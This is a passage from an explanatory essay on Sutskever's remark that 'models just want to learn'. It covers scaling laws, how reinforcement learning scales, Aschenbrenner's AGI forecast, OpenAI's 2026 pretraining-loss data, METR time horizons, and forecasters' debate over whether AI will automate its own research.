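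This would explain how a model's abilities can change greatly while its loss falls smoothly, which Kaplan's team had also suggested. But the argument shows only that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, not that training will ever reach that loss. Gwern acknowledged that reaching it might have taken more text than exists. Gwern wrote "I don't know" about which abilities would come next, but guessed that models would solve WinoGrande, a common-sense test, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters.

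A model could also lower its loss by memorizing but, as in the earlier example of sums, this stops being worthwhile when the data is varied enough. In one set of video games, programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and got worse at others. Programs trained on thousands of levels began to cope with levels they had never seen. Gwern thinks size helps too, because a large network works like a crowd of smaller models. Those that have memorized different examples give different answers on new cases, and these tend to cancel out.

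Amodei's example of broad data producing generalization was the move from training GPT-1 on fiction to training GPT-2 on web pages. Kaplan and colleagues later trained models on an extended version of GPT-2's dataset and found that as the loss on web pages fell, the loss on books and Wikipedia fell almost in step, with a roughly constant gap. This is better evidence than Amodei's recollection, and it suggests adding to Sutskever's remark that what models learn carries over if the data is broad.

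### The bitter lesson

Amodei says the hypothesis in Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is "basically the same" as the one in his own memo. The two overlap, but Sutton's lesson is a historical claim about research methods, while Sutskever's remark is about how networks behave. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's summary, the essay's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where building in human knowledge helped for a while, but general methods did better as compute became cheaper.

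Those general methods include search as well as learning. A chess program that wins by examining millions of positions is evidence for the bitter lesson even if it never learns, but it is irrelevant to Sutskever's remark. The remark could also be true and the lesson false. If compute stopped getting cheaper, for instance, networks might learn just as well as before, but researchers who built in human knowledge to save compute could stay ahead.

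Sutton doesn't see language models as the bitter lesson's greatest success. Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, paraphrases his objection as roughly that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and custom-built practice environments to learn how to use Excel. Patel doubts that Sutton would put it this way. In 2026, Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that agents should learn from their own experience rather than from people. They called synthetic data, which models generate for training, "a big mistake", and Sutton estimated that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

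Amodei agrees it is puzzling that models need trillions of tokens, far more words than any human sees, but he guesses that this doesn't matter. Humans start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas a network starts from random numbers, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning. Learning from the text in a model's context would then lie between long-term and short-term human learning. When Patel asked why companies build environments for particular programs, Amodei replied that the aim is breadth, as it was with GPT-2, rather than teaching every skill separately. If he is right, each new skill should need less special training as the range of environments grows, and companies could check this.

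Sutton's former student David Silver, by contrast, raised more than $1 billion in 2026 to build systems that learn without human data, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. His earlier program AlphaZero beat the leading chess engine without studying any human games. Language is harder to learn this way, because there are so many possible sequences of words that an untrained model would almost never produce one that earns a reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason RL on language models always starts from a pretrained model. Sutton may be right that human text is a crutch, but nobody has yet built a working language model without it.

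### Does reinforcement learning follow the same pattern?

Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that RL now scales as pretraining did. On mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks, he said, the gains are log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. Patel had said that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL, but Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had published one in October 2025. Theirs is an S-shaped curve that levels off:

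R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

With B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 hours of computing, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60% would solve 24% of the problems after 1,000 hours, 40% after 10,000 and 56% after 100,000. On a log scale of compute, extending a straight line through these three points gives about 73% at a million hours, but the formula gives just under 60%. Log-linear gains and a curve that levels off can therefore look the same until late in training.

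Khatri's team tested the formula on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Some recipes that led at first fell behind with more compute, much as Sutton would expect. One ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the team calculated the network's final layer with greater numerical precision. The software that produced the answers and the software that trained on them had been computing slightly different probabilities, and RL is very sensitive to such differences. The apparent limit on learning was partly a numerical obstacle, like those on Amodei's list of seven factors.

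The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of training problems, and larger models had higher ceilings. A company that keeps enlarging its models and adding new tasks could see steady gains even if each run levels off. Amodei's report is therefore compatible with Khatri's curves, but Amodei gave no figures that would let anyone check. On any fixed test, the gains must eventually stop, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems.

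Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two RL runs and could hardly tell the fits apart. When they continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

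How much a model gains from RL also depends on its pretraining. Shen and colleagues trained small models on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model's loss after pretraining predicted how well it would do after a given amount of RL, and models that had seen more games improved faster. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced good moves that the model already preferred, but on hard ones it also brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen. For the smallest model in this comparison, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. These percentages may not apply to commercial models, but a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text also gained more from RL after longer pretraining.

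## What the remark can and cannot forecast

The remark's best-known appearance in a forecast is in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) opens his first chapter with it and calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In concrete terms, he means a model that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

### Where the date comes from

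Aschenbrenner estimated that the compute behind leading models was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. He estimated that better algorithms added another half, because each unit of compute did as much as 3.2 units had the year before. Together, these gains multiply "effective compute" by ten every year, and by 10,000 over the four years after GPT-4. He then added gains from "unhobbling", or letting a model make better use of what it already knows, for example by reasoning step by step or using tools.

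The rest of the forecast is a judgment about how much more capable this increase would make models. In his view, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so a similar increase should bring a similar jump. He estimates that the earlier jump took between 4.5 and 6 orders of magnitude, so four would be a little short, and unhobbling would have to make up the difference. The 2020 scaling law predicts a 37% lower loss from 10,000 times the compute, but nobody has a formula for predicting from that loss whether a model could do an AI researcher's work.

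The remark plays no part in this calculation. Without it, the date would still be 2027, whereas a change in either trend would move the date. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public datasets and recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data turned out to be worth 12 times as much compute, and better models 3.7 times. If the two multiply, the gain is about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, roughly half of Aschenbrenner's figure, and the 10,000-fold increase would take just over five years instead of four. (The leading companies may have done better, since they train far larger models and don't publish their recipes.)

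The remark gives Aschenbrenner a reason to trust the trends. He wrote that his claim "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Few people believed in those lines at the time. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out that he was an AI investor and reported that most experts did not expect AGI to develop from language models.

### Excuses, induction and cost

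The worry that nothing could count against the remark is most serious in forecasting, because a forecaster can blame any slow year on an obstacle that somebody will remove next year. Chinchilla showed that people can name an obstacle and test it beforehand, but a forecaster also needs a deadline. Without one, nobody can refute "Progress will resume once the labs fix pretraining" until the labs have fixed it.

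Another objection is that past success doesn't guarantee the next step. Amodei accepts this, yet in his early 2026 interview with Patel he was about 90% confident that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He gave roughly even odds that it would take only one to three years. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and the other half to his doubts about tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, such as writing a novel.

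Induction can justify that much confidence about loss, but probably not about compute or abilities. Kaplan's team observed their loss trends over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute, so extending them by another four is not reckless. The compute trend is less reliable, because ten more years at Aschenbrenner's rate would mean 100,000 times as much compute, and whether that happens depends on investors, power stations and chip factories. Abilities are harder still to predict, because nobody has a long record of which ones appear at which loss.

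The remark also doesn't help predict how much data, compute or money it will take to remove an obstacle. In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers were running short of good training data and that commercial pressure favored smaller, cheaper models. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that a gain that takes 100 times as much compute when a model is answering takes about 10,000 times as much in RL training. Ord has also argued that the cost of running AI agents is rising exponentially, and that some now cost nearly as much per hour as people.

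Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view on the cost of running models. A comment on it proposes a good test of whether the gains will become unaffordable. They will if the cost of running models on a set of tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do. The cost objection weakens Aschenbrenner's argument less than it weakens the remark, because his compute trend is already partly a forecast of spending.

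### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever is himself the most awkward critic of the remark, at least as Amodei reads it. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research, "just with big computers". He said that models generalize dramatically worse than people, so he doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

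Sutskever compared a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but AI companies build models like the first, because they collect every contest problem they can find and train on variations of them. This would explain why models do so well on tests but make silly mistakes at work.

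This contradicts the stronger view that scale and a list of known ingredients are enough, but not the core of the remark, since the models, like the first student, learned what their training offered. It isn't quite a new obstacle either, because the loss may be falling while the model learns in a way that transfers badly. Sutskever's complaint is about the gap between the training task and everything else, which he didn't need to consider when he predicted that large networks would learn to translate.

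A few days after the interview, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He had told Patel that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Sutskever, whom Aschenbrenner quotes in his epigraph, therefore expected AGI in this demanding sense in 2030 at the earliest.

### Three flat years and a drop

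In November 2026, OpenAI published the best evidence on whether scaling stalled. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. That claim is close to a technical version of Sutskever's remark. To support it, Pachocki released the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

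In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for the evaluation group METR. Across 13 models since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. At those rates, six months of 2026 lowered the loss by more than the previous three years had.

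Under a smooth scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor should shrink by the same percentage every year, so each drop should be smaller than the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell sharply. Neither the flat period nor the sharp fall looks like a smooth scaling law. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, reported on the slowdown as it happened.

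*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a mundane explanation for the drop, based on reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used the spare compute it had built up. The timing fits, but gw presents this explanation only as the baseline that other hypotheses have to improve on.

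If gw is right, the episode supports the remark but also shows that it is little help in predicting dates. The models began to improve again once people cleared the obstacles, much as Amodei would have expected. But someone who believed the remark would have made the same prediction in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and would have been wrong about the timing twice. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data as confirming what he had been saying for a year, but would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. OpenAI hasn't yet published that version, and without it nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from larger training runs and how much from better ones.

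The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss without any change in ability. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the pattern, and a token change in 2024 would not by itself produce a drop in 2026.

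### How much came from scale

The models improved greatly during years when pretraining loss stayed roughly flat. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes a cleaner comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

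The research group Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models combined more RL with more compute when answering, so the two effects are hard to separate. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, did not speed up. That test allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL had not focused on such conditions. This is roughly what one would expect from Sutskever's story of the two students.

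Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, draws the same line between the two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He says the loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the RL that follows. The reverse problem appeared in 2026, when the loss broke its trend while two broad capability indexes stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis for this gap, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

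The success of RL depended on both new methods and scale. Researchers had to find a form of RL that worked on language models, and then the gains came from using a great deal of compute on it. Smaller inventions seem to have added less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Gundlach and colleagues, who tested five popular refinements to the network and its training and found that together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5. Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on network design hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was to stop very large training runs from breaking down, which made it possible for companies to use more compute.

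This leaves the forecaster with a problem, because companies can budget for compute years ahead but can't schedule inventions.

### Aschenbrenner's forecasts so far

METR's time horizon is the most direct measure of progress towards an automated researcher. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in another year, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

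The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid an earlier METR analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human times are systematically wrong.

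| Forecast from 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Correct for mathematics, coding and other work with checkable answers |
| Models can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | Not yet due, but on course |
| The US government starts some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |

Patel cites a report by Anthropic that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. The figure depends on what Anthropic counts as leading. Even so, it would have sounded absurd to most of Aschenbrenner's critics in 2024.

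He predicted the outcome more accurately than how it would come about. On OpenAI's figures, pretraining did not follow a straight line from 2023 to 2026. Unhobbling, which he had found the hardest part to quantify, made up for the shortfall. He deserves credit for including it, but a forecast that adds up several sources of progress can come out right because one did better than expected while another did worse. His success is therefore weaker evidence for straight-line extrapolation than it looks.

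### What forecasters disagree about now

By November 2026, the debate had moved from whether scaling works to whether AI can speed up its own development. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel changed his mind because of mathematics, where AI went from school competitions to a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He thinks AI is even better suited to AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, and Ord has argued that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions. AI companies can do without new concepts, since they mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. A system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore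 make a lot of progress. Patel's example is the transformer, which his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

Patel also relies on METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that Anthropic's use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a plausible alternative in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when its coding agents were too weak to explain the change, and Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company had one such jump, so Anthropic's may be the gain from large-scale RL, which OpenAI had seen a year earlier. If so, the speed-up is a one-time gain that has already happened, not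 the start of a feedback loop.

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about the loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked both about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

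Kokotajlo expects that when the supply of compute and real data is roughly fixed, better AI will find ways to use the same resources more efficiently, which will produce still better AI, and that this will continue for many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too thin. Kokotajlo replies that AI companies are close to automating their research, and he thinks it slightly more likely than not that they will do so in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as needing enormous amounts of data to then "melt away relatively quickly".

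Neither man disputes that networks learn when they have what they need. Amodei lists data and compute as things that people supply. The remark does not cover how far ingenuity can replace them when the supply stops growing, so someone could accept it fully and still side with Erdil.

The remark does bear on a smaller question that Patel asked them, whether AI research is really verifiable. If a model can run a short experiment and see at once whether its idea worked, developers have a clear objective to train on, and judging by the record since 2024, models will probably get very good at such research. But if the ideas that matter can only be tested in training runs that take months and cost a lot of money, a model will get rewards too rarely to learn much, and developers will lack one of the ingredients on Amodei's list.
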